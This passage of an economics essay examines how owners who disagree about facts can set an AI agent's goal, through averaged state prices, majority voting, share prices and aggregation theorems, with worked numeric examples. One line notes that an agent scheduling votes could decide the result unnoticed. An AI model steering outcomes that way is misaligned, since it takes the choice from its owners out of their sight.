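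Zierhut and Hara are more doubtful about Makowski's idea. They report that without spanning, an economy with a finite number of people almost never has an equilibrium of this kind, however large it is. Their model allows unlimited short selling, whereas Bisin and colleagues assume a continuum of firms and let identical firms choose different plans to suit different investors. Makowski's idea is therefore more promising for a small listed company than for a firm like Alice and Bob's, whose two owners may have nobody to sell to.

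Carceles-Poveda and Coen-Pirani (2009), in *Shareholders' unanimity with incomplete markets*, studied a more ordinary setting, where households with different incomes trade shares and decide how much their firm should invest. The owners all want the same investment if doubling all inputs doubles output and no household has reached its borrowing limit. Owners who have reached the limit want the firm to invest more than the others do. Bisin and colleagues (2025) call this setting rather special because the firm's decisions don't change how investors can protect themselves against risk.

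### What owners tell the manager

To use either average, a manager has to know each owner's personal state prices. Drèze and colleagues admit that in large listed companies these valuations have "no natural channel of expression". Planning over many years is harder still, since one extension of the Drèze rule requires knowing the preferences and shareholdings of everyone who will ever own the firm. In later work, Drèze gave a small board of directors a veto over plans that also need majority approval, which makes it more plausible that the people with the final say know one another's views.

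An AI agent could ask every owner for their valuations as often as it liked, but the owners might not answer honestly. If Alice truthfully reports 0.7 for high demand and Bob reports 0.05 instead of his true 0.3, the average falls to 0.375. Expand then scores 75, so the agent stays with Steady. Bob avoids a loss of 10, but Alice forgoes a gain of 30.

Drèze and colleagues point out that exaggerating can hurt the owner who does it. If Alice doubles both of her prices, to 1.4 and 0.6, to get more influence, and Bob reports his honestly, the averages become 0.85 and 0.65. The agent would then be willing to spend up to 1.5 today to earn a guaranteed 1 later, which Alice doesn't want either. The agent could also detect her exaggeration, because her prices imply that a bond is worth 2 when its market price is 1.

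Neither safeguard works against Bob. His reported prices of 0.05 and 0.95 still add up to 1, so they fit the price of the bond and don't make the firm invest too much. Market prices can't expose his lie because the manager needs the owners' reports for payments that people don't trade.

Actual side payments create another reason to lie. Suppose the agent makes Alice compensate Bob for whatever loss he reports. If Bob reports a 0.15 probability of high demand, his half of Expand appears to be worth 15, so he can claim a loss of 25 instead of 10. Alice may fear a large bill, which gives her a reason to understate her gain. If she reports 0.55, the average is 0.35 and Expand scores only 70, so the agent keeps Steady and the owners miss a deal both would have liked.

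Drèze and colleagues compare this to paying for a public good such as a park, because all the owners have to share one plan. Their theory assumes that owners don't act strategically, and they leave truthful reporting for further research.

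## Voting on the organization's plan, from 1979

Voting requires less from owners than averaging their valuations, because each owner only has to choose between two plans. The manager needs no state prices, and nobody makes side payments. Owners also gain nothing by exaggerating. Bob could pull down the average by misreporting his belief, but in a vote between Expand and Steady, the most he can do against Expand is vote for Steady.

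Alice and Bob would tie, so suppose that Carol joins them and each owns a third of the firm. Unlike in the earlier examples, Carol cares only about expected money here, so that the dispute is about facts alone. She gives high demand a probability of 0.45, just above the 0.4 needed to prefer Expand, so Expand wins by two votes to one. Carol's belief decides the result because it lies between the other two. Steady would win if her probability fell to 0.39, but nothing would change if Alice's rose to 1.

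The middle belief can also determine the choice among more than two plans. Suppose the agent could borrow money for a bigger expansion, called "Stretch", which pays 280 if demand is high and loses 90 if it is low. The owners would have to cover the loss. The table shows what a third of the firm is worth to each owner.

| Plan | To Alice (0.7) | To Carol (0.45) | To Bob (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
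| Expand | 46.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Stretch | 56.3 | 25.5 | 7.0 |

Alice and Carol prefer Expand to Steady, and Bob and Carol prefer Expand to Stretch, so Expand, Carol's favorite, beats both. This is an example of the median voter theorem, which Duncan Black published in 1948. It applies when the plans lie along a single scale, here from cautious to bold, and each voter likes a plan less the further it is from their own favorite.

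A majority vote does not measure how much each owner gains or loses. If Expand replaces Steady, Alice gains 20, Carol gains 3.3 and Bob loses 6.7. If Bob were certain that demand would be low, he would lose 26.7, more than the other two gain together. A majority would still vote for Expand, but the Drèze rule would select Steady because the average probability of high demand would be about 0.38.

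### The 1979 theorem

Simon Benninga and Eitan Muller proved in *Majority Choice and the Objective Function of the Firm Under Uncertainty* that, even when markets are incomplete, a firm can find a plan that a majority of its initial shareholders will always approve. They also proved that all firms can follow such plans at the same time. Both results assume "current spanning", which means that other assets on the market can replicate what each firm pays under its current plan.

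Benninga and Muller's condition is about the firm's current plan, whereas the 1974 spanning condition was about the new plans it might adopt. A firm running Steady meets Benninga and Muller's condition if people can trade a bond, but a firm running Expand meets it only if some other asset also pays more when demand is high.

By the same theorem, only the initial shareholders care about the plan. The previous section's breakdown of an owner's gain suggests why. If other assets can copy the firm's payments, nobody needs to hold its shares after trading. The plan then affects people only by changing the value of the shares they held before trading, so people who started with none are unaffected. Benninga and Muller also showed that in a complete market the majority has the textbook goal, so the firm maximizes market value.

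### How majorities go in circles

Suppose the three owners must choose a charging standard for their firm's products. The industry will adopt Red, Green or Blue, and the firm will earn 300 if it has picked the same one and nothing otherwise. Alice gives the three standards probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Bob gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and Carol gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. A third of the firm is then worth the following amounts:

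| Firm's standard | To Alice | To Bob | To Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Green | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Blue | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Alice and Carol prefer Red to Green, Alice and Bob prefer Green to Blue, and Bob and Carol prefer Blue to Red. Whichever standard the firm has, two of its three owners want to replace it. The owners agree about values and each has a clear ranking, but majority voting doesn't give the group one. Economists call this a Condorcet cycle. The median voter theorem doesn't rule it out because the three standards don't lie along one scale.

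An agent that followed every majority would never stop switching plans. Suppose each switch costs the firm 15, or 5 per owner. The two owners who want a switch expect to gain at least 10 each before that cost, so they would still vote for it. After three switches the firm would be back where it started, and each owner would be 15 poorer.

If the owners take only two votes, the order decides the result. If they vote first between Red and Green and then between the winner and Blue, Blue wins. If they start with Green against Blue, Red wins, and if they start with Red against Blue, Green wins. An AI agent that schedules the votes would therefore choose the standard, perhaps without anyone noticing. Averaging doesn't help the owners choose, since all three standards have the same average value.

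### The largest owner

Some plans survive every majority vote. DeMarzo (1993), in *Majority Voting and Corporate Control*, proved that, apart from exceptional cases, such a plan is the best one for the firm's largest shareholder, even if that shareholder owns far less than half the shares.

A rough argument shows why, for a firm that can adjust its plan in at least two ways, such as how much to produce and for which customers. If no majority wants any small change, the plan must already be some owner's ideal, which makes that owner neutral about small changes. Suppose the neutral owner has 20% of the shares and another owner has 30%. On any proposed change, the remaining 80% must split so that neither side has more than half of all the shares. If the proposal is altered little by little until the owner with 30%, and nobody else, changes sides, the side they leave drops from at most 50% to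 at most 20%. The other side then has at least 60%, so a majority wants a change and the plan isn't stable. A plan can therefore be stable only if no owner has more shares than the neutral one.

The result doesn't guarantee that a stable plan exists. If Alice owned 40% of the firm and Bob and Carol 30% each, any two of them would still have a majority, and the three charging standards would still form a cycle.

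DeMarzo also considered a board of directors that controls which plans come to a vote. Shareholders outside the board can still vote, but they have no influence on what the firm produces, because the board can avoid offering any plan it doesn't want.

Courts also have to decide how many shares make an owner dominant, because in Delaware controlling shareholders have legal duties that ordinary ones don't. *Shareholder Voting Power* (2026) recounts how, in litigation over Elon Musk's pay, the court treated him as Tesla's controlling shareholder although he had only 22% of the votes. Delaware's lawmakers then passed a law saying that owning less than a third of the voting stock isn't enough on its own to make someone a controlling shareholder. If everyone votes, an owner with 22% needs the support of only about 36% of the other shares to win, and fewer if some owners don't vote.

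According to *The Voting Premium* (2026), studies consistently find that a share with a vote is worth more on average than one without. Measured by one method, the difference is largest around shareholder meetings. For some firms, however, studies have found that voting shares are worth less.

### How large a majority prevents cycles

In 1996 David Kelsey and Frank Milne proved that markets and votes inside firms can reach equilibrium at the same time. *Endogenous Firm Objectives* (Renström and Yalçin, 2001) describes their result as one in which people and firms trade at given prices while each firm chooses its plan by some internal rule for group choice. The proof also covers firms whose production affects people directly, as pollution does. It doesn't guarantee that every voting rule works, and simple majority rule can fail, as the charging standards show.

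One remedy is to require more than a simple majority for a change. Tvede and Crès, in *Voting in Assemblies of Shareholders and Incomplete Markets*, worked out how much more. They call a plan stable if no alternative has the support of more than a fraction ρ of the shares. With S possible states and J firms whose shares people trade, they proved that a stable plan is certain to exist only if

ρ ≥ (S − J) / (S − J + 1)

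and that any ρ this high is enough.

The difference S − J measures how incomplete the market is. Owners who have traded agree on the value of the J kinds of shares, so their personal state prices can differ in only S − J dimensions. Tvede and Crès apply Joseph Greenberg's 1979 theorem about voting on choices with several dimensions.

| Dimensions of disagreement left after trading | Majority that guarantees a stable plan |
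|---|---|
| 0 | None needed, since owners agree |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 9/10 |

The charging standards example shows why the threshold is two-thirds. The owners' beliefs differ in two dimensions, because any two of the three probabilities determine the third. With two dimensions, three owners can each favor a different direction, and a proposal can please two of them at the expense of the other. Each switch therefore gets exactly two-thirds of the votes. If the owners required more than two-thirds, no switch would pass and the cycle would stop.

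But the firm would then keep whichever standard it started with, even if it picked that standard at random. Tvede and Crès acknowledge that high majorities protect the status quo. With nine dimensions of disagreement, owners of a tenth of the shares could block any change. A real firm may face far more possible futures than there are assets to trade, so the majority needed for the guarantee would be close to unanimity. Tvede and Crès point out that the requirement can be lower, even below two-thirds, under extra assumptions about owners' preferences and how they are distributed.

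Tvede and Crès's theorem is consistent with Benninga and Muller's because the two apply to different economies. Benninga and Muller assume that other assets can copy each firm's current payments, while Tvede and Crès assume that no firm's payments can be copied from those of the other firms.

Even a stable vote can differ from the Drèze average. Tvede and Crès give an example with four equal shareholders and a two-thirds rule. If we plot the owners' personal prices as the corners of a four-sided figure, the only stable prices are where its diagonals cross, and the average is elsewhere. If one owner's prices move further out along the same diagonal, the average moves but the crossing point doesn't. The vote for Expand likewise stayed the same when Bob became certain of low demand.

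### Owners who trade before they vote

The theorems so far assume a fixed set of voters, but owners who expect to lose a vote can sell their shares. Suppose Bob expects Expand to win. His third of the firm would then be worth 20 to him. Alice offers him 40, and he accepts. She now has two-thirds of the votes and chooses Stretch, under which Bob's old shares are worth 56.3 to her.

Alice and Bob are both pleased with the sale, but it lowers the value of Carol's shares to her from 30 to 25.5. She would have been better off under Steady, the plan she voted against. She couldn't have stopped the sale by outbidding Alice. She would have paid at most 34.5 for Bob's shares, because they were worth 30 to her under Expand and buying them would have prevented the 4.5 loss on her own shares.

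Levit, Malenko and Maug (2024), in *Trading and Shareholder Democracy*, studied this problem in a model with a very large number of small shareholders. The shareholders trade, then see public news about a proposal, and then vote. They differ in how favorable the news must be before they support the proposal, perhaps because of their patience, taxes, social concerns or beliefs.

In one example, an investor asks shareholders to replace the firm's directors with others who favor quick profits. If people expect the proposal to pass, impatient investors value the firm more and buy shares from patient ones. The new shareholders are then likely to pass it. If people expect it to fail, patient investors buy shares instead, and it is likely to fail. Two identical firms can therefore end up with different owners and opposite strategies. Shareholders can also get stuck with the strategy that is worse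 for them as a group.

In this model, easier trading always helps shareholders if a board makes the decision, but it can hurt them if they vote on it themselves. When investors can buy more shares, those with the strongest views buy enough to outvote the moderates. A plan that is worse for moderates can also lower the share price, which hurts shareholders who sell.

An agent that used the share price to judge whether its owners liked a decision could draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the impatient investors have bought shares. The price depends on the least impatient of them, who was barely willing to buy. The vote depends on the middle shareholder, who is more impatient. The welfare of the original shareholders depends on the average shareholder after trading, who may be more impatient still. If so, lowering the majority needed to pass the proposal would raise shareholders' welfare but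 lower the share price.

Levit and colleagues find that a board can do better than a vote, but only if it serves the people who will own the firm after trading. Even patient owners can benefit from an impatient board, because they can sell to impatient buyers at a higher price. The comparison leaves out the board's expertise and the risk that the board will serve its own interests. Shareholders also will not always agree to such a board. In an earlier version of the paper, *Trading and Shareholder Voting* (2019), they warn that shareholders who plan to buy may prefer decisions that keep the price low.

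Trading shares doesn't always make the result of a vote worse. Renström and Yalçin study a monopoly whose shareholders vote on how much it produces. If the shareholders realize that buying shares will change the vote, and they can sell short, they trade until they all want the efficient output. Without short selling, the firm usually produces too little.

Expectations can also undermine very large majorities. *Production in incomplete markets* describes a model in which two plans can each defeat the other. This can happen because people's shareholdings depend on the plan they expect, so each plan can face a different set of votes. It would be impossible with a fixed set of voters.

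### Projects that everyone likes and nobody starts

Owners who disagree about facts may also vote down a project that each of them would have started alone. Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2019), in *Belief Polarization and Investment*, consider a group that votes on whether to invest and can later vote to abandon the project and sell what is left. The members have the same information and values, but some expect faster growth than others.

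Suppose Alice and Bob each own half of a firm and every decision needs both votes. A project costs 100. Both think its first year is equally likely to be good or bad. After a good year it is worth 140. After a bad year, the owners can sell the equipment for 80 or carry on, which brings in 200 if the market recovers and nothing if it doesn't. Alice puts the chance of recovery at 0.5, so carrying on is worth 100 to her. Bob puts it at 0.2, so carrying on is worth 40 to him.

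| After a bad year | Value of the project to Alice | Value of the project to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| They carry on, as Alice wants | 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 100 = 120 | 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 40 = 90 |
| They sell, as Bob wants | 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 80 = 110 | 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 80 = 110 |

Alice and Bob would each start the project if they could also decide when to end it. But Bob knows that Alice will refuse to sell after a bad year. Because of this, the project is worth only 90 to him, less than it costs, so he votes against it and it doesn't go ahead.

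The problem arises because the deciding vote passes from the pessimist, who can block the investment, to the optimist, who can later block the sale. The further apart their beliefs are, the more the pessimist expects to lose from the optimist's decision. Garlappi and colleagues point out that both would gain if the pessimist alone could end the project. In the example, each would then value it at 110.

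When they invest, the owners could also give their agent a standing instruction to make the sale. After a bad year Alice would want to cancel the instruction, but she would need Bob's vote, so the sale would go ahead if they disagreed.

In the 2019 model, groups with an odd number of members avoid this problem under simple majority rule, because the person with the middle belief decides both votes. But *Group-Managed Real Options* (2022), by the same three economists, finds that when groups must also choose when to invest, groups of any size can reject projects that a majority of members would have started alone. Groups also invest later than a single decision-maker would.

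Averaging the members' beliefs doesn't solve the problem either. *Ambiguity and the Corporation* (Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak, 2017) studies a group that does this with fixed weights. News can still change how much each member's belief influences the next decision. Members who foresee a decision they will dislike may oppose the investment at the start, even though everyone thinks investing is best. Trade usually helps, because the member who values the firm most can buy out the rest, but it sometimes leads to too much investment.

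### One vote on the goal or many votes on decisions

An AI agent could easily poll its owners about every decision. But a series of votes can leave every owner worse off, even if each vote has a clear winner. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol vote on three projects in turn. Each project makes two of them better off by 10 and the third worse off by 30, with a different owner losing each time. All three projects pass by two votes to one. Each owner gains 20 and loses 30 in total, so all of them end up 10 worse off.

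If the owners voted once on a lasting rule for all three projects, they would all support "go ahead only if the total gain is positive". The agent would then reject every project. But to apply the rule, it would need to know how much each owner gains or loses, which brings back the problem of getting owners to report honestly.

A lasting goal also has to survive changes in ownership. If a simple majority can rewrite the goal at any time, investors can buy enough shares to change it, as Alice did when she bought out Bob. A supermajority requirement makes that harder, but it may also bind later owners to a goal that most of them would reject. That may be acceptable to protect a broad goal, but a supermajority requirement is harder to defend for everyday decisions because it would leave the firm unable to respond to events.

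A vote on the goal also wouldn't settle the original dispute. Alice, Bob and Carol would vote unanimously to maximize expected money, but that wouldn't determine whose probability the agent should use. They could vote on the probability too, in which case Carol's 0.45 would win, or they could vote only on the goal and take the probability from a betting market.

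## What a share price measures when investors disagree about facts, from 1977

A listed firm already has something like a betting market on its future, because people trade its shares every day. Its owners could tell an AI agent to maximize the share price and leave the forecasting to investors. That would work in a complete market, where people could bet for or against every outcome. But on a real stock market, it is easier to bet on a firm than against it. Investors who like the firm can buy its shares, while those who dislike it and own none have to sell short, which many can't do or find too costly.

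Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when potential investors disagree about a share, its price reflects only what the most optimistic minority expects (summarized in Bart and Masse 1981, *Divergence of Opinion and Risk*). The number of shares is fixed, and they go to whoever will pay most. Pessimists who can't sell short can only stay away, so someone who thinks a share slightly too expensive has the same effect on its price as someone who thinks it worthless.

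Suppose many investors, like Alice, give high demand a probability of 0.7, while many others, like Bob, give it 0.3. Nobody can sell short. Expand is worth 140 to Alice's side and 60 to Bob's. If the whole firm is for sale, its price depends on how much money Alice's side can spend.

| Money available to Alice's side | Price of the firm under Expand |
|---|---|
| 140 or more | 140 |
| Between 60 and 140 | Whatever they have, such as 100 if they have 100 |
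| 60 or less | 60 |

In the middle row, Alice's side spends all its money buying the whole firm. In the last row, it can't afford all the shares, so Bob's side must hold some, and the price falls to what Bob's side will pay. QuantEcon's *Asset Pricing III*, a lecture on speculation, also distinguishes markets where one group can afford every share from markets where no group can. A rise in the price from 100 to 140 may therefore mean only that the optimists have more money, and an agent could easily mistake it for good news about demand.

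Disagreement alone can also raise the price. If Alice's side moved to 0.8 and Bob's to 0.2, the average belief would still be 0.5, but the price could rise from 140 to 160. An agent that maximizes the share price therefore has a reason to prefer plans that divide investors. It would choose Expand over a plan that pays a certain 110, even if the true probability of high demand were 0.5, so Expand would bring in only 100 on average.

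The finance scholar Doukas describes research that predicts disagreement lowers prices, mostly from models in which anyone can sell short freely. Where short selling is limited, the effect on price can depend on why people would have sold short. *Asset Prices Under Short-Sale Constraints* (Bai, Chang and Wang, 2006) finds that these limits raise the price when people would have sold short only to reduce their risk. When people would have sold short because they knew something, the limits keep that knowledge out of the price, so other investors face more uncertainty and may pay less.

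### Owners who sell and owners who stay

If Bob is about to sell, he favors Expand at a price of 140, as he did when the highest bidder set the price. If he has promised to keep his shares, he still wants Steady. His beliefs and values are the same in both cases, so to serve him, the agent also needs to know when he plans to sell.

If Alice came to agree with Bob about demand and both were about to sell, they would both tell the agent to choose Expand. Neither would think it was the better plan, but they would be relying on buyers who did.

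### Buying in order to resell

Miller's optimists pay what they think the firm's future payments are worth. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, showed that investors may pay even more than that if they can resell. In their model all investors have the same information but interpret it differently, nobody can sell short, and each group has enough money to buy every share. The price then follows a simple rule:

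price now = the highest, among all groups, of γ × E(next dividend + next price)

Here E is a group's own expectation, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts money arriving one period later.

To see what the rule implies, suppose a firm adopts a plan called "New Drink". It will test the drink in one city next year, and the year after that the drink will earn either 100 or nothing. For simplicity, there is no discounting. Everyone thinks the test is equally likely to go well or badly, but they disagree about how much it will reveal. Believers think the drink has a 90% chance of success after a good test and a 10% chance after a bad one. Skeptics think the chances are 60% and 40%.

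| | Value to believers | Value to skeptics | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a good test | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| After a bad test | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Today, if they had to keep the shares | 50 | 50 | |
| Today, if they can resell | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Both groups think the drink will earn 50 on average, yet the price is 65. Skeptics expect to sell to believers for 90 if the test goes well, which they consider far too much. Believers expect to sell to skeptics for 40 if it goes badly. So each group is willing to pay 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 today. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, Scheinkman and Xiong (2004) describe the right to sell to a more optimistic buyer as an option embedded in the share price. They suggest overconfidence as one reason why investors' beliefs differ. In this example, the option is worth 65 − 50 = 15.

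The original example has no final date. A share pays a dividend of 0 or 1 each period, γ is 0.75, and two groups disagree about how likely a dividend is to follow the last one. If each group had to keep the share forever, the first would pay 1.33 after a period without a dividend and 1.22 after a period with one. The second would pay 1.45 and 1.91 in the same two cases. The second group values the share more in both cases, so one might expect it to always hold the share at those prices.

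But the first group is more hopeful that a dividend will come after a period without one. At a price of 1.45, its members would buy the share, wait for a dividend, and sell to the second group for 1.91. They value this strategy at 1.75, so they bid up the price after a period without a dividend. The second group then expects more from reselling to the first, which pushes up the price after a period with a dividend, and so on. The prices settle at 24/13, about 1.85, and 27/13, about 2.08 (the paper misprints this as 2.04). Both are higher than either group's valuation of the dividends.

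Harrison and Kreps call it a "heroic assumption" that everyone knows what the price will be in every future situation. They think some speculation would remain if people could sell short, but it would be harder to see. Investors in their model also never change their minds about how dividends arise. Stephen Morris relaxed this assumption in 1996, and QuantEcon's *Speculative Behavior with Bayesian Learning* explains how traders in his model revise their beliefs as new dividends arrive.

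Resale makes the share price a poor way to compare plans. Suppose the firm could instead license its recipe for a guaranteed payment of 55 in two years. Every investor expects licensing to earn more than New Drink, but an agent that maximizes today's share price will choose New Drink, because the firm would sell for 65 today under that plan and only 55 under licensing. Owners who sell today gain 10 from that choice. The investors who buy from them, now or after the test, pay 65 in total for a firm that earns 50 on average, whichever group is right about the test, so together they lose an average of 15.

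### Owners who pay for speculation

*Executive compensation and short-termist behaviour in speculative markets* (Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) shows that shareholders may want short-sighted decisions and pay managers to make them, though people often blame such decisions on managers who take advantage of shareholders. In the paper's multi-period model, investors disagree, and the share price includes the value of reselling to people who may be too optimistic. The best contract for current shareholders may then reward the manager for the short-term share price at the expense of the firm's long-run value.

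For example, the drink firm's owners could pay a manager 1% of today's share price or 1% of what the firm finally earns. The first contract pays 0.65 for New Drink and 0.55 for licensing, so the manager chooses New Drink. The second pays an average of 0.50 for New Drink and 0.55 for licensing, so a manager who doesn't mind waiting chooses licensing. Owners who plan to sell today prefer the first contract, and owners who plan to stay prefer the second. An AI agent instructed to maximize today's share price would choose New Drink, as a human manager does under the first contract.

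Huang, Chang and colleagues (2021) report empirical support for the theory in *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets*. If the theory is right, owners who overwhelmingly approve a goal based on the share price may be voting for a higher selling price, at the expense of people who don't own shares yet.

### A contract for shareholders who disagree

Other economists have looked for a contract that would lead a manager to choose a plan all the shareholders prefer. Bianchi, Dana and Jouini (2021), in *Shareholder Heterogeneity, Asymmetric Information, and the Equilibrium Manager*, assume that shareholders see how much the firm produces but not which plan the manager chose. Shareholders and the manager can all trade claims on every possible level of output, so pessimists can act on their beliefs as easily as optimists.

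In this setting, all the shareholders can support the manager's plan only if the manager receives a fixed percentage of output and has the same beliefs and patience as the *representative shareholder*, an imaginary person who, if given the firm's whole output, would not want to trade any of it at market prices. If shareholders have the same beliefs but differ in patience, the most patient ones will own most of what the firm produces in the distant future. The right manager must therefore become more patient about that future, and a manager with average patience would be too short-sighted.

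Bianchi and colleagues concede that such a manager may be impossible to find. It might be easier to build an AI agent that fits the description, but its designers would have to know what every shareholder believes.

*Equilibrium CEO Contract with Belief Heterogeneity* (2021), a companion paper by the same economists, changes the contract instead. The manager's pay depends only on how much the firm produces. Shareholders can trade claims on that output freely, but the manager may not. Without this ban, a manager could secretly depart from the plan shareholders expect and profit by trading on that knowledge.

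The pay also has to vary with output in a particular way. Let φ(y) be the manager's pay when output is y, and φ′(y) the part of one more unit of output that goes to the manager. Let m(y) and r(y) be the weights that the manager's and the representative shareholder's beliefs give to output y, and let u′ be the extra utility from a little more money. For every level of output, the contract must satisfy

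φ′(y) × m(y) × u′(φ(y)) = μ × (1 − φ′(y)) × r(y) × u′(y − φ(y))

The left side is the value of a little more output to the manager. The right side is its value to the representative shareholder, multiplied by a constant μ. Because the two values are proportional at every level of output, the manager judges small changes of plan as the representative shareholder would.

If the manager and shareholders have the same beliefs, a fixed percentage of output meets this condition. If the shareholders agree with one another but the manager is more optimistic, the manager should receive a smaller percentage when output is very high, to offset the optimism. A more pessimistic manager should receive a larger percentage.

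When shareholders disagree, even a manager with accurate beliefs may need an unusual contract. In one example, half the shareholders are too optimistic and half are too pessimistic by the same amount. They all agree about how risky the firm is, but the representative shareholder overestimates the risk. The manager's percentage is highest for middling output and falls toward zero when output is very low or very high. Compared with a fixed percentage, this makes the manager focus more on extreme results. Call options instead pay managers more when results are very good, which encourages them to take risks.

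All parties favor the same plan if they take market prices as given, shareholders correctly predict which plan the manager will choose, and the manager's contract ensures that this plan maximizes both the manager's utility and the market value of what is left for shareholders. To prove that such contracts exist, the paper starts with what the firm could produce after paying the manager, and then constructs a firm that fits. The proof doesn't guarantee a suitable contract for an existing firm.

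The shareholders in the paper also have the same attitude to risk and no wealth outside the firm, so the contract deals only with disagreement about facts. To use the contract for an AI agent, the owners could replace the pay with a score. The trading ban would have to cover every account the agent controls.

### How much investors disagree

These theories assume that investors still disagree when they have the same information. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* by surveying clients of the asset manager Vanguard. They collected 46,419 responses between February 2017 and June 2020 and linked them to the clients' holdings and trades. The average respondent was 60 years old and had $520,000 at Vanguard.

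On average, respondents expected the US stock market to return 4.6% over the next year. The 10th percentile of the answers was −1% and the 90th was 10%. To see whether the same people stayed optimistic, Giglio and colleagues looked at those who had answered at least five times. Lasting differences between individuals explained 47.5% of the variation in their one-year forecasts, while changes over time that they all shared explained 5%. The rest came from changes specific to each person and from measurement error. Age, gender, wealth and place of residence explained little of why some people were more optimistic than others.

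Investors acted on these beliefs much less than simple theories predict. Someone who expected stock market returns to be one percentage point higher held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares. A standard model without trading costs predicts about 6 points for investors with a fairly typical attitude to risk. Correcting for measurement error raised the estimate to about 1.2 points. The estimate was 3.6 points among confident investors who traded often, checked their accounts frequently and had tax-advantaged accounts, though that figure is imprecise.

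Changes in people's beliefs barely predicted when they would trade. But when they did trade, their beliefs helped predict whether they bought or sold shares, and how many. Average forecasts fell by more than four percentage points in the stock market crash of March 2020, yet portfolios changed only slightly.

The survey supports the assumption that disagreement lasts. It gives less support to the idea that the most optimistic investors promptly buy up all the shares. Most of these clients also find it hard to sell short or borrow money to invest, so a pessimist can do little more than hold no shares. But the survey covered individuals, not hedge funds or other professionals, who may trade more readily on their beliefs. Its questions were also about the whole stock market, and investors could disagree more about one firm's untested plan because they have less past evidence about it.

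### Information that no single owner has

The main defense of share prices is that they can combine information from many people. Suppose a thousand café owners each know how well the new drink sells in their own café, but nobody knows the total. If those with good sales buy the firm's shares and those with poor sales sell them, the price will move toward what total sales justify. An agent could then learn from the price something none of the firm's owners could have told it. The price would be less informative if café owners with poor sales had no shares to sell and couldn't sell short.

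Harrison and Kreps go further and argue that a share has no objective value when people with the same information can reasonably disagree, and that the relevant value is the one the market produces by combining their opinions. That value is hard to accept as a goal for the drink firm's agent, because the market values New Drink above licensing even though every investor thinks licensing will earn more. The investors also start with the same information, so trading can't combine knowledge scattered among them.

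An agent that distrusts the share price may still do worse by relying on its own forecast. In *Noise*, Black (1986) argues that noise makes markets somewhat inefficient but often prevents people from taking advantage of the inefficiency. It is safer for the agent to treat the price as one piece of evidence about demand, and to give it less weight when short selling is difficult or investors are buying mainly to resell.

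Even a reliable share price would reflect only the value of the plan investors expect the agent to follow. To compare Steady with Expand, the agent would need a separate market for each.

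## Combining beliefs and values into one goal, 1955 to the present

Owners who don't want to leave their goal to investors could build one from their own opinions. They would combine their probabilities into one set and their utility functions into one function, and give both to the agent. The agent could then score any plan by its expected utility, including plans that have no market price. It is hard to combine the owners' opinions in a way that preserves whatever they agree on.

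### Harsanyi's theorem

This is possible if the owners differ only in their values. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities, that each person maximizes expected utility, and that the group does too. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two plans, so is the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

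group utility = w₁ × Alice's utility + w₂ × Bob's utility

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people that needs little mathematics. Put each owner's utility on a scale from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and let the group's utility be 0 when both owners get their worst. Now take an outcome that is worth a to Alice and b to Bob, and compare two gambles on a fair coin:

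| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Alice gets a, Bob gets b | Both get 0 |
| Second gamble | Alice gets a, Bob gets 0 | Alice gets 0, Bob gets b |

Alice has a 50% chance of a in both gambles, and Bob has a 50% chance of b in both. Neither cares which gamble the group takes, so the group must be indifferent too. If W(a, b) is the group's utility, this means that

½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

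Since W(0, 0) = 0, the group's utility is the sum of one part for Alice and one for Bob: W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). In Alice's part, W(a, 0), Bob always gets his worst outcome, so the group must judge gambles exactly as Alice does. Her part must then be her own utility multiplied by a fixed number, w₁. The same reasoning gives Bob's part.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* shows that if a group violates the rule about agreement only slightly, its goal is still close to a weighted sum.

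But the proof fails at its first step if the owners disagree about the coin. If Bob thought that heads had a probability of 0.1, he would believe he had a 10% chance of b in the first gamble and a 90% chance in the second, so he would no longer be indifferent. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) compares roulette, where the probabilities are known, to a horse race, where each bettor has to estimate them. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, as in roulette, but owners judging a business plan usually have to make their own estimates, as bettors on a horse race do.

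### When beliefs differ too

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, looked for a general procedure that would combine beliefs and values separately. They made three demands:

- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities.
- If the members all have the same beliefs, the group has those beliefs too.
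- The group always chooses a Pareto optimal plan.

They proved that only a dictatorial procedure for beliefs, in which the group copies one member's probabilities, meets all three.

Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) reached a similar result for one group with given beliefs and values, without requiring a general procedure. It required only that the group maximize expected utility and respect its members' agreements. His *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* considers two owners whose beliefs differ and whose utilities are neither the same nor exact opposites, even after rescaling. If the group must prefer any plan that both owners prefer, it has to copy one owner's beliefs and values completely. If it must also prefer any plan that one owner prefers and the other is indifferent about, even copying one owner fails, because the group would be indifferent whenever that owner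 is.

An example shows where the demands collide. Alice and Bob's firm needs a new office, and the owners score three cities as follows:

| City | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Oslo | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Rome | 0 | 10 | 10 |

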